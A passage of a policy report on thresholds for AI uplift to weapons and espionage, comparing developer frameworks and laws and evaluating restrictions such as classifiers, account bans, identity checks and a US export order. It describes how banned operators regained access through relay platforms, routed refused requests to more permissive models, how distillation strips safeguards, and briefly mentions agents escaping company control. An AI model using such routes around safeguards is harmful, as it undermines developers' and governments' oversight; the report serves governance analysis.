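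Access to weapons is a separate limit, and cheap drones weaken it. If the armed group in the example acquired drones that raised its chance of having a weapon within reach from 50 to 90 per cent, the same help with planning would add 2.9 percentage points instead of 1.6. An assessment of uplift therefore needs revising when an actor gets new equipment, as well as when a developer releases a new model.

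## Setting a threshold for unacceptable uplift

When Anthropic tested whether its models could steer a simulated drone into a parked vehicle, Opus 5 succeeded on 80 per cent of flights. The company had not said publicly what score would be too high, so readers had to decide for themselves whether the result was alarming. A threshold is a level of capability, uplift or risk at which a developer or government must act. Stating it before testing matters because a company with a finished product has good commercial reasons to find any result acceptable.

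### What a threshold has to specify

"Significant help to foreign spies" is too vague to be a threshold, because two honest assessors could read the same trial results and disagree about whether a chatbot had crossed it. The next table makes the phrase specific enough to apply. Its details are invented and only illustrate the form.

| Part | Vague version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Hostile states | A service with trained analysts, none of whom reads the language |
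| Task | Espionage | Writing an accurate report on a foreign arms programme from public sources |
| Gain | Significant help | A success rate at least 10 percentage points higher than with the tools of 2023 |
| Severity | Serious harm | The report would let the service copy the weapon |
| Confidence | Enough evidence | The developer cannot rule out such a gain with 95 per cent confidence |
| Action | Appropriate steps | The developer offers the model only to customers it has identified |

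Uplift needs to be measured against a baseline from a fixed date, because a developer could otherwise compare each model with the previous one and never reach the threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. For one of its thresholds, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests comparing with a world that has only the best models of 2023.

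The level of confidence a threshold requires can matter more than the size of the gain. In the imaginary trial with 80 analysts, the chatbot raised the success rate by 15 points, with an interval from −6 to +36. A developer that acts only on proof of a gain of at least 10 points would do nothing, while one that acts unless it can rule out such a gain would have to act. The two developers would make different decisions even after the trial with 320 analysts, where the interval runs from +5 to +25.

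OpenAI leans towards the cautious rule. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. OpenAI is less precise about how good the safeguards must then be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the standard "super vague" and says it is unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

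A threshold has little effect unless it commits the developer to an action. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. If a model reaches Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI paused work on its Astra model in August 2026 after finding that it might have reached the Critical level for hacking. The company also made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing they need. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model had reached that level. Thresholds can therefore delay a developer's work and increase the computing it needs, which gives the developer a reason to set them high.

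### Capability, uplift and expected harm

A capability threshold depends on what the model can do by itself. OpenAI's Critical level for hacking is mostly a capability threshold. A model reaches it if, given tools but no human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them. Testers can check this quickly for every new model. But the score is the same whoever uses the model, even though an amateur and a trained intelligence service may gain very different amounts from it.

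An uplift threshold depends on how much a model helps people. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology if it gives people with basic training enough extra help to create a known biological or chemical threat. This kind of threshold is closer to the actual danger, but measuring uplift properly takes a trial with human participants, and the developer may release another model before the results are ready. The threshold also doesn't account for how many people would try to create such a threat.

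An expected-harm threshold accounts for the number of attempts and the damage each success does. It comes closest to what a government cares about but is the hardest to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests a compromise in which a company uses estimates of harm to set its capability thresholds, then bases most of its decisions on capability.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object to relying on capability alone. They argue that unless someone measures risk, nobody can tell how much a safeguard has reduced it or whether the reduction was sufficient. The criticism is fair, but a bad estimate of risk would not settle either point.

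### Ten more deaths a year

Suppose armed groups make 50 attempts a year at some kind of attack. Two per cent succeed, and each success kills 20 people. Chatbots then raise the success rate to 3 per cent and change nothing else. Multiplying attempts, success rate and deaths gives:

Before: 50 × 0.02 × 20 = 20 expected deaths a year

After: 50 × 0.03 × 20 = 30 expected deaths a year

The chatbots cause 10 more expected deaths a year. But no single attack kills more than 50 people, so the chatbots would not cross a threshold of 50 deaths in one incident even after 100 years and 1,000 extra deaths. They would not cross the table's threshold of 10 percentage points either, because the success rate has risen by only one point.

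Several attacks can also succeed in the same year. If the attempts are independent, the chance that three or more succeed in a year, causing at least 60 deaths, rises from about 8 to 19 per cent. A limit on the yearly total would account for this increase, but a limit per incident would not.

An attack that would kill 1,000 people also adds 10 expected deaths a year if chatbots raise its annual probability by one percentage point. A limit of 50 deaths per incident covers this attack but not the scattered ones. One reason to treat the two cases differently is that a single disaster can overwhelm hospitals or start a war in a way that scattered attacks usually don't. But anyone who defends the difference should give that reason, because the expected number of deaths is the same.

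### How expert estimates become a risk figure

Murray and colleagues did this kind of calculation for hacking. They built nine scenarios, each with four factors: the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance an attack succeeds, and the damage it does. They used case studies and reports on real attackers to estimate a baseline for each scenario, with little or no AI. Then they asked how each factor would change if the attackers had a model with a given score on two standard hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench.

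Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for one scenario. Each gave a figure and a range, discussed disagreements with the others, and then estimated again. For the remaining scenarios, the researchers used language models in place of the experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from everyone's ranges and multiplied the factors together, which produced a distribution of possible yearly damage in dollars.

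Suppose three experts agree that there are 50 attempts a year, that each successful one kills 20 people, and that 2 per cent now succeed. If they put the new success rate at 2, 3 and 7 per cent, their estimates of extra deaths are 0, 10 and 50 a year. The median is 10, but the highest estimate raises the mean to 20. A threshold of 15 extra deaths a year would be crossed using the mean but not the median, so whoever sets the threshold has to specify which one to use.

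The human experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100 per cent. Their disagreement also grew as the test tasks became harder. The simulated experts were more confident than the humans and usually predicted less uplift, so a developer that used them to save money could underestimate uplift and be too confident in the estimate.

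In the model, AI increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. All four factors contributed, and neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more. One of the two exceptions was espionage by the most capable of five tiers of attacker, institutions that run top-priority operations for a state.

This may be because a chatbot leaves all four factors in the model, and therefore their product, unchanged. There are only a few such institutions, and a chatbot doesn't create more of them. Their governments decide how many operations to run, and their staff can probably already do what the 2025 models could do on the two tests.

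This is weak evidence that a major service gains little. Better models have come out since, and a service that saves labour with AI, as the Russian operation did, may attempt more. Counting damage in dollars also suits ransomware much better than espionage, because a stolen war plan has no market price and its owner may never learn of the theft. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. The method is still useful for identifying which of the four factors two people disagree about.

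### Current rules compared

The main published rules come from three developers, the European Union and California. OpenAI still treats its *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation, but in May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, specifically for the European and Californian rules.

| Text | Harm that counts | Risks covered | Conventional attack or espionage |
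|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Hacking only |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | Severe harm, including over 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | CBRN weapons, hacking, manipulation, loss of control | Hacking only |
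| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, July 2026 | Existential threats, destabilised global systems and similar | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Names weapons development but does not yet test for it |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, September 2025 | Severe harm | CBRN weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research, misaligned AI | Hacking only |
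| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Large-scale effects on the EU | CBRN weapons, hacking, manipulation, loss of control | Hacking, plus any other risk a developer identifies |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property, in one incident | CBRN weapons, unsupervised acts by a model, loss of control | Mainly unsupervised hacking |

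None of them sets a working threshold for help with a conventional attack. They cover espionage only when it involves hacking, so none covers a chatbot that researches microwave weapons from public sources or drafts messages to a possible informant.

### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which risks get a threshold. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible path to severe harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

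Help with a conventional attack easily meets some of these criteria. The path to harm is fairly clear, engineers can test flight software in simulations, and deaths are immediate and irreversible. It usually fails the severity criterion because few strikes kill thousands of people.

The "net new" test excludes fewer of the recorded cases than one might expect, because OpenAI asks whether the outcome was possible with the tools of about 2021 at that scale, for that actor or at that cost. States have had guided missiles for generations, but a guided rocket may be new for an armed group with no software engineers. An intelligence service that could always profile foreign officials may now be able to profile a hundred times as many.

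Espionage less clearly meets the last criterion, because its harm often takes years to appear and a government can change its codes or move a threatened source. However, it can't take back a stolen design. Stolen designs might also be worth hundreds of billions of dollars in total, though probably no single theft accounts for that much.

OpenAI has already dropped persuasion from the framework for similar reasons. Persuasion did not meet the criteria, and OpenAI now deals with political manipulation through usage rules and investigations. It also moved nuclear weapons to a list of topics for further research, partly because nobody can fully study their development without classified information. The same difficulty affects conventional weapons, since the best evidence about what a foreign missile programme lacks is usually secret.

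The second OpenAI document sets its lowest tier for hacking surprisingly high. That tier covers technical help to live operations that use known methods, and its examples include coordinated campaigns against several organisations and advice that helps a campaign last longer. Much cyber espionage fits this description. A model reaches the second tier when it gives small organisations substantial uplift by removing the bottlenecks that keep them from hacking on a larger scale. The Russian operation that Anthropic found might belong in either tier, because its methods were familiar but it was extensively automated.

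The older framework will probably change soon. According to Constantin, OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the document because it no longer fitted the systems it was building. No replacement is known as of November 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new safety reviews at each stage of a model's development. These are mostly a response to agents that escaped the company's control, which is a different problem from a foreign officer using a chatbot that follows instructions.

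### Anthropic's policy and weapons research

Anthropic comes closest to setting a threshold for conventional weapons. One of its four thresholds covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. The examples include weapons development, energy, robotics and AI.

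For now, however, Anthropic tests only for automated AI research, which it considers easier to assess and likely to speed up everything else. The threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. A model could excel at missile engineering without meeting either condition. The groups in the recorded weapons cases were mostly small, so even a threshold for weapons research set at this level would be far above the help they received.

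One feature of the policy that would be useful in a threshold for espionage or conventional weapons is its wording on novel chemical and biological weapons, which focuses on whether a model can stand in for scarce experts. The policy describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model crosses the line if the team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. This test can be adapted to an arms bureau, which is also likely to have money and competent staff but lack one particular expert.

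The other is a willingness to name states as actors. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy history that it added a threshold in March 2025 for substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes developing CBRN weapons. In the July 2026 version, the recommended standard for automated research extends to users backed by top-tier states. Developers can therefore write thresholds for capable actors as well as novices, but they may not be able to keep to them. Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone.

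Everything else is left to Anthropic's usage policy, which forbids customers from designing weapons. OpenAI's usage policies likewise ban the development, purchase and use of weapons, including conventional ones. These policies restrict customers, but they don't set how capable a model must be before its developer has to test it further or withhold it. When Anthropic published its drone scores, none of the thresholds in its policy referred to them.

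### Google DeepMind and the EU code

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. For misuse, they cover help with CBRN weapons, hacking and manipulation, and they depend on whether the model adds expected harm on a severe scale. The CBRN threshold concerns actors with low to medium resources, which excludes major states. This wording is closer to an expected-harm threshold than the other developers' wording, although the company still has to infer the harm from capability tests. The wording is from September 2025, by which time Google DeepMind had published three versions in sixteen months, so it is worth checking for a newer one.

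The European Commission published its code of practice in July 2025 to help developers of the most capable general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires a company to define measurable tiers of risk, based on a model's capabilities where possible, and to decide in advance which it will accept, but it does not supply the figures. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy from an organisation that tests AI models, follows the same approach and has placeholder sections for a developer to fill in.

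The code requires developers to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. Developers must also look for other risks, including to public security, so a company could decide that its chatbot's help to foreign intelligence services was one of them. But the AI Act ties such risks to significant effects on the EU market. Helping a Russian drone team attack Ukraine, or helping China plan against Taiwan, would not clearly meet that condition, however serious the consequences.

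### What California's law covers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines catastrophic risk but lets companies set their own thresholds for identifying it. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that includes these thresholds.

The law defines a catastrophic risk in two steps. The developer's model must be foreseeably likely to make a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property or loss of it, in a single incident. (The word "likely" is loose here. The law requires a foreseeable and material risk, not a probability above one half.) The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

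- by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The casualty limit counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so an attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 40 would exceed it. OpenAI's version mentions only deaths, but it gives the figure as one example of severe harm, so it may also cover serious injuries.

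Chatbot help to a human who is planning a conventional strike would almost certainly fall outside the law, even if the strike killed 500 people. A missile with an ordinary warhead is not a CBRN weapon. The planner supervises the work and makes the decisions, so the model isn't acting without human oversight, and it hasn't escaped anyone's control. The Yemeni rocket and the Chinese air-defence software would both be excluded for these reasons, regardless of the number of casualties.

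The Russian drone swarm is a harder case because its design let a drone choose a person and detonate without a human decision. But Claude wrote the software under the team's direction and would not be flying the drone. The second item would apply only if the program on board were itself a frontier model, which is unlikely on a small drone's computer. Killing an enemy soldier in war is also usually not murder.

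Espionage can qualify only under the second item. An AI agent that hacked a ministry on its own would be carrying out a cyberattack, but copying the ministry's email would rarely injure anyone or destroy $1 billion of property. The harm might come months later, when an army used the email to plan an attack, and a lawyer would have to argue that the two events were a single incident.

The law also excludes risks from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't escape responsibility by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, so the law in effect uses a baseline without AI. The exclusion covers an answer that matches a textbook, but it may not cover one that a model assembled from forty documents in three languages, because nobody has published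 that conclusion in a similar form. It also applies only to information, so it may not cover correcting a user's faulty design, which seems closer to a service. No court is known to have decided either point.

The law also excludes lawful activity by the US federal government, but not by other governments. This difference has little effect on conventional weapons, which the law mostly doesn't cover. California wrote the law to address AI disasters, and there is no sign that it meant to regulate foreign armies' staff work.

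### Keeping thresholds for catastrophes

People who want thresholds only for catastrophes can point out that states already have the means to attack one another. A chatbot that saves a major intelligence service some hours does not give it a new capability. If the threshold were any measurable gain to a foreign intelligence service, every good translation model and coding agent would cross it at release, so it couldn't help a developer choose between models.

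Acting on such a threshold would have large drawbacks, because a developer can't withhold translation and programming as easily as help with a virus. Journalists and the analysts of friendly governments would lose the help too, while a hostile officer could turn to an open-weight model. Anthropic similarly argues that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

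A company's attention is also limited. OpenAI says its high bar is meant to give the most severe risks the attention they deserve. Each threshold needs tests, experts and people to debate borderline results, so a safety team that manages thirty thresholds may handle the important ones badly. Developers still ban accounts for weapons work and spying that fall below the bar.

Counting a foreign military's loss as harm is also a problem. The Chinese anti-torpedo system, for example, would hurt the American navy by protecting Chinese sailors. A threshold for military uplift therefore requires a view on who deserves to win a war, unlike a casualty limit for a pandemic.

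### Setting lower thresholds

One argument for lower thresholds is that small harms add up. Ten extra deaths a year from one kind of attack is a small number in world affairs. But if chatbots had the same effect on 30 kinds of attack, they would cause 300 extra deaths a year without any single incident killing more than 50 people. Judging each increase separately against the limit would allow all 30.

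The balance between armed forces can also shift without any incident. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. Submarines deter a nuclear attack because they are hard to find, but new sensors might find them by the 2040s, decades before the navies that built them expected to replace them. Two nuclear powers would then have less reason to feel safe, even though no one had died and no chatbot had answered a question about killing anyone. Pruet and colleagues add that general advances have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The marine chronometer, which let sailors work out their longitude, was invented for commercial navigation but also brought distant countries within reach of European navies.

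In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, Remler (2026) argues for thresholds that explicitly cover military use and espionage. He wants governments to judge Chinese models by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones. In his view, a system that can run a hacking campaign by itself is dangerous whether or not a better one exists. He adds that comparisons with American models make policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

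Remler's approach avoids the shifting baselines described earlier, but it doesn't establish uplift, because China's army may have been able to do a task for years before a Chinese chatbot could. His argument is stronger when applied to the spread of open-weight models to countries and groups that never had the ability.

A weakness of the balance-of-power argument is that nobody can measure the effect. If chatbots raised the yearly chance of a war that kills 100,000 people by one hundredth of a percentage point, that would also be 10 expected deaths a year, but no test could detect the change. Chatbots might equally lower the chance of war, if better translation and analysis helped two governments understand each other. The chronometer example also shows a drawback of strict thresholds, because one strict enough to stop the chronometer would have kept it from merchant ships as well. Pruet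 and colleagues also quote Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, who thinks AI's military effect depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it, which a chatbot's developer can neither see nor control.

### Two levels instead of one

The two positions conflict less if different thresholds can lead to different actions. Withholding a model from everyone is drastic, so a high severity threshold suits it. The addition argument does not justify withholding a model over a gain of one percentage point, but it does justify finding out whether the gain is real and how many actors share it. A lower threshold could therefore require only more testing and a confidential report to a government, which would barely affect other users.

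A threshold for unacceptable uplift should cover a narrow task, since "military uplift" as a whole would include most office work. Developing software that guides a weapon is a good candidate. Few civilians need the complete version, engineers can test it in simulations, and in at least one recorded case the chatbot seems to have replaced people the group could not easily hire. Reading public documents about a foreign navy is a bad candidate for the opposite reasons. Covert recruitment falls in between, because the messages look like ordinary correspondence but the surrounding instructions often don't.

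A limit on the yearly total makes more sense for the lower level than a limit per incident. An assessor could estimate how many groups have the hardware but lack a programmer, how many attempts each would make, and how much their chance of success would change, then publish a range for each estimate. The ranges would be wide, but anyone who thought the total too high would have to say which estimate was wrong, which they can't do if the threshold is only the phrase "severe harm".

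Developers can't fill in all of these numbers. They know what their models can do and some of what their users ask for, but not how many rockets a group has in storage or how many linguists a foreign service employs, which governments sometimes know. Governments also have to decide whose armed forces the threshold protects. Anthropic and OpenAI now make that decision themselves whenever they ban one country's engineers and sell to another's.

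## Choosing restrictions and checking that they work

A developer that sets a threshold commits to act when a model reaches it, but still has to work out which action would help. The options range from refusing one request to barring all foreigners from using a model. The table lists eight, roughly in order of reach.

| Restriction | Who it mainly stops | Lawful users who lose most |
|---|---|---|
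| Refusals by the chatbot | People who state a harmful purpose | Novelists, historians and reporters who write about violence |
| Classifiers | People who need help in a narrow field, such as explosives | Arms-control monitors, mine-clearance engineers, forces under attack |
| Monitoring across sessions | People running long projects | Journalists and lawyers with confidential material |
| Account bans | People with no easy way back | Anyone the developer bans by mistake |
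| Regional limits | Ordinary people and firms in the region | Scholars, dissidents and civilian scientists there |
| Identity checks with trusted access | People who can't show a legitimate reason | Freelancers, small charities, people who need to stay anonymous |
| Reports to governments | People whom a government can reach | People whom the developer wrongly reports |
| Export controls | Foreign customers of companies that obey the law | Citizens of allied countries, foreign employees |

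### Measuring the benefit and the cost

A restriction takes away only the difference between the chatbot and the actor's next-best tool. Let s be the chance that the restriction keeps the actor off the chatbot, p₁ his chance of success with it, and p₂ his chance with the fallback, such as an open-weight model:

Uplift removed = s × (p₁ − p₂)

Suppose an armed group would succeed at some task 10 per cent of the time without AI, 25 per cent with an open-weight model and 35 per cent with a developer's chatbot before any restriction. If a restriction blocks the group 60 per cent of the time, and the group uses the open-weight model whenever it is blocked, its success rate falls by 6 percentage points. A developer that ignored the open-weight model would calculate a fall of 15 points.

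An assessor can measure how much a restriction hinders lawful users by recruiting those it is most likely to affect, such as a reporter checking a government's account of a missile strike, a scholar of naval history, an arms-control monitor and an engineer from a country under attack. Each brings tasks from their real work and does half of them with the restriction on and half with it off. The assessor then counts the tasks the restriction kept them from finishing and the extra hours it added to the rest. Many people who meet a refusal give up without complaining, so counting complaints would be easier but would miss them.

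Arms-control monitors will probably lose the most from restrictions, because someone estimating a foreign missile's range asks many of the same questions as an engineer trying to extend it.

### Refusals and classifiers

Refusals work best against people who openly state a harmful aim. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer. It also refused when two Iranian security units explicitly asked for profiles and propaganda, but it helped them with much of their surveillance software. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard blocked the work.

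Classifiers can be stricter in a chosen field without making the chatbot more cautious about everything else. Anthropic recently introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, but its September report gives no figures for how many harmful requests they catch or how many lawful ones they block. Explosives requests are probably easier to classify, since relatively few civilians need detailed help with large bombs. Weapons development is harder to separate from ordinary engineering, because a drone that delivers medicine needs much of the same flight software as one that carries a warhead.

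Even an accurate classifier will block mostly lawful requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose a million requests a day involve weapons, and 200 of them come from people the developer wants to stop. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest would stop 180 harmful requests and about 10,000 lawful ones. About 98 per cent of the blocked requests would be lawful. That may be acceptable if a block delays a student by ten minutes, but not if it leaves an air-defence crew without repair instructions.

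The best evidence that classifiers reduce uplift comes from biology. A researcher outside the United States spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with Claude. Classifiers on stronger models blocked this kind of work, so all of the conversations took place on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical and that a stronger model would have provided substantially more. The estimate is the company's own, and nobody measured what the researcher would have done otherwise.

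Restricting people to weaker models could hinder weapons work more than espionage, because even a weak model translates and summarises well. Sonnet 5 did far worse than Opus 5 at steering a drone into a vehicle, so an engineer restricted to Sonnet 5 would have had much less help with that task.

### Which safeguard did the work?

Developers often stack safeguards, which makes it easy to credit the wrong one. Mahato addresses this with a simple piece of accounting for biology assistants. Let P be 1 if the developer's own safeguards stop a request and 0 if they don't. Let D be 1 if an added filter stops a request that gets past them. Then the final result, I, is 1 if anything stopped the request:

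I = P + (1 − P) × D

Mahato then calculates selectivity, which is the share of risky requests that the safeguards stop minus the share of harmless requests they stop. One test used 47 sets of matched questions, each with a risky and a harmless version of the same topic. Two combinations of chatbot and filter, both built on Claude Opus 4.5, met the study's standard and stopped all 47 risky questions.

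But Anthropic's own safeguards had already stopped all 47 risky questions, so the filters had none left to catch. Opus alone had a selectivity of 55 percentage points. One filter left this unchanged, and the other lowered it by four points because it stopped two more harmless questions. Anyone who looked only at the final result would have concluded that both filters worked.

On 104 new pairs of risky and harmless questions, Opus alone stopped 92 risky questions and 31 harmless ones. Adding one filter stopped three more risky questions and no more harmless ones. Adding the other instead stopped no more risky questions and 11 more harmless ones, though some of those 11 may be unreadable verdicts, which Mahato counts against the filter. Even the better combination stopped 30 per cent of the harmless questions, above the study's preset limit of 20 per cent.

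Mahato also tried to check whether edited answers had lost their risky content. The study required automated graders to judge the direction of a known change correctly in 90 per cent of cases, but they managed only 36 to 59 per cent. The method therefore shows which safeguard acted, but not how much useful help remained in the answer. Measuring that for weapons or espionage would take an uplift trial.

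Recording which safeguard stopped each request would improve tests of the new weapons classifiers. A tester could write the requests in pairs about the same hardware, one for a search-and-rescue team and one for an attack. It would be harder to agree on which requests to label harmful than it is in biology, because some people would call an attack on an invading army lawful defence.

### Monitoring and bans

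A chatbot developer can judge a long project better than a single request. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of an ordinary user's sessions and correctly flags 30 per cent of a weapons developer's. If the flags are independent and reviewers look only at accounts with at least three flags in ten sessions, they will see about 62 per cent of the weapons developers but only one in 8,800 ordinary users. An arms-control scholar who writes about missiles every day might be flagged as often as a weapons developer, so a person has to read the conversations before closing an account.

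Monitoring also requires the developer to keep conversations. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company keeps customers' data from its Fable model for 30 days, and admits that this causes real problems with customers. A reporter protecting a source, for example, might reasonably choose another product. To measure what monitoring achieves, a developer can have its own staff run harmless imitations of weapons projects without telling the reviewers, then record how many the reviewers find and how quickly.

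An account ban can only stop work that the actor hasn't finished. The Malian surveillance platform kept running after Anthropic banned its designer. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and can produce a dossier on any phone number without a court order.

Other actors return after being banned. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operators of a platform that let dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions, use Claude in countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic also worked with partners to take down the relay networks and warned other AI companies and governments. The operators regained access within days and were developing the platform again within weeks. The platform also began sending more permissive models the biology requests that Claude would refuse.

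Suppose such an operator needs four days to return after a ban, and each new set of accounts lasts 30 days. He loses 4 days out of every 34, or about 12 per cent of his time. If the developer finds the new accounts after six days instead, the operator loses 40 per cent. Fast detection therefore matters a great deal, and a developer should publish how long banned actors stay away as well as how many it bans.

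Companies can make it harder for banned users to return by sharing what they know about them. Anthropic found a propaganda account in Kenya through a tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. But if one company wrongly bans someone and shares the warning, that person could lose access to every major chatbot.

### Regional limits and identity checks

Most of the users in the recorded spying and weapons cases worked in or for countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The regional limit didn't keep them out, though it may have cost them money and exposed them to unreliable resellers. Outsiders can't count the people who gave up because of the limit, so the recorded cases make it look weaker than it is.

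Regional limits place a heavy burden on civilians. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, though a few had notable potential for harm. An effective regional limit would have stopped all the projects, including work that might help patients anywhere.

Identity checks are more precise. If Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. Under trusted access, a developer offers certain abilities only to people it has vetted. Anthropic concludes that trusted access is the only safe way to provide its models' most advanced biology abilities.

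A similar programme could let a mine-clearance charity or a Ukrainian drone manufacturer use abilities that the public can't. It would be fairly good at stopping an amateur bomb-maker but less effective against an intelligence service, which has experience with false papers and front companies and may not need them. The bird flu researcher worked in a credible institution, and a defence engineer also has a real employer. The programme therefore has to establish what the employer will do with the help, which it can't learn from a passport.

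Developers can test the checks by submitting applications from invented organisations and counting how many are approved. To measure the burden on lawful applicants, they should count how many they reject and how many days the others wait. A reporter covering an invasion may need an answer that afternoon, and a dissident may be unable to give her name.

### Telling governments

Governments can take some actions that developers can't. A customs officer who knows about a shipment can stop it, whereas closing the buyer's account doesn't. A navy that learns of a handbook about its ships can change what its sailors post online. Anthropic doesn't report what governments did with its findings on the Iranian naval handbooks.

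The benefit of reporting users to governments is hard to measure because governments rarely say which tips helped them. They could confidentially tell an independent reviewer how many reports led to action and how many were wrong. A report can do much more harm than a refusal. A scholar whose request is blocked by a classifier may lose an hour and can try another source, but a scholar reported as a suspected spy may lose a visa or a job. The developer also has to choose which government to tell, and so takes a side if the user is working for another government.

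### The export-control order on Claude Fable

The US Commerce Department went much further on 12 June 2026. It sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the company's most powerful models, launched only days earlier. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. According to Fortune (2026), the order included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic employees without US citizenship. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) adds that it covered citizens of allied countries and that restricting use by nationality alone was difficult. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone.

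The government gave no public reason at the time. Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that those safeguards limited help with cybersecurity tasks, so the concern was apparently hacking rather than conventional weapons or intelligence from public sources. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and said other public models could do the same things.

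Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the directive's most likely legal basis. The act lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department has often used such letters to control chip sales to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The department withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's announcement that it would begin restoring access the next day.

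The order reliably kept foreign spies off two models for 18 days because it blocked everyone from using them. It would not have stopped any of the spying or weapons cases that Anthropic published in September, because none of those users had access to either model. If Anthropic was right that other models could do the same work, p₁ and p₂ were almost equal and the order removed very little uplift. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making that claim, and the government has not published evidence that would let anyone check it.

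Nationality is also a poor guide to a user's purpose. The order covered a Canadian nurse and a Ukrainian air-defence engineer, but if Anthropic had managed to apply it as written, an American working for a foreign intelligence service could have carried on.

### How long a restriction can matter

A restriction can keep an ability from an actor who can run open-weight models only until one of those models does the task equally well. If open-weight models reach that ability nine months after the best closed models, and a developer takes two months to introduce the restriction, the restriction can withhold the ability for at most seven months. After that, it may still inconvenience the actor or alert the developer.

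This lag varies by task, so a single figure would be misleading. In Anthropic's September tests, the open-weight Kimi K3 almost matched the leading models at linking accounts in the easier cases, so restricting Claude on that task would gain hardly any time. Kimi K3 did much worse than Opus 5 but better than Sonnet 5 at steering a drone into a parked vehicle. Restricting Opus 5 on that task might therefore help for a while, but it would already be too late to restrict Sonnet 5.

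To convert these score differences into months, an assessor has to find out when a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. The September tests cover too few older models to establish that date. Running them on last year's closed models would be a cheap way to find it.

The lag also depends on how well developers protect their models from being copied. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of using more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to help train its Qwen models, and says that a model trained this way doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards. By November, Willison was running a version of Qwen on his laptop. Anthropic also says that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, stopped trying to copy Fable's hacking ability because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to copying an older Claude model and a model from an American competitor.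 If that is true, strong safeguards can lengthen the lag, but only if every developer at the frontier has them. Both accounts are again one company's claims about its competitors.

An armed group without suitable computers or anyone who can set up a model may depend on public chatbots for longer than a state. The lag is therefore a tighter bound for China's army than for a cell in northern Yemen.

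### Whose armed forces to protect

Each of these restrictions needs a rule about whose attacks it should prevent. Three simple rules give very different answers.

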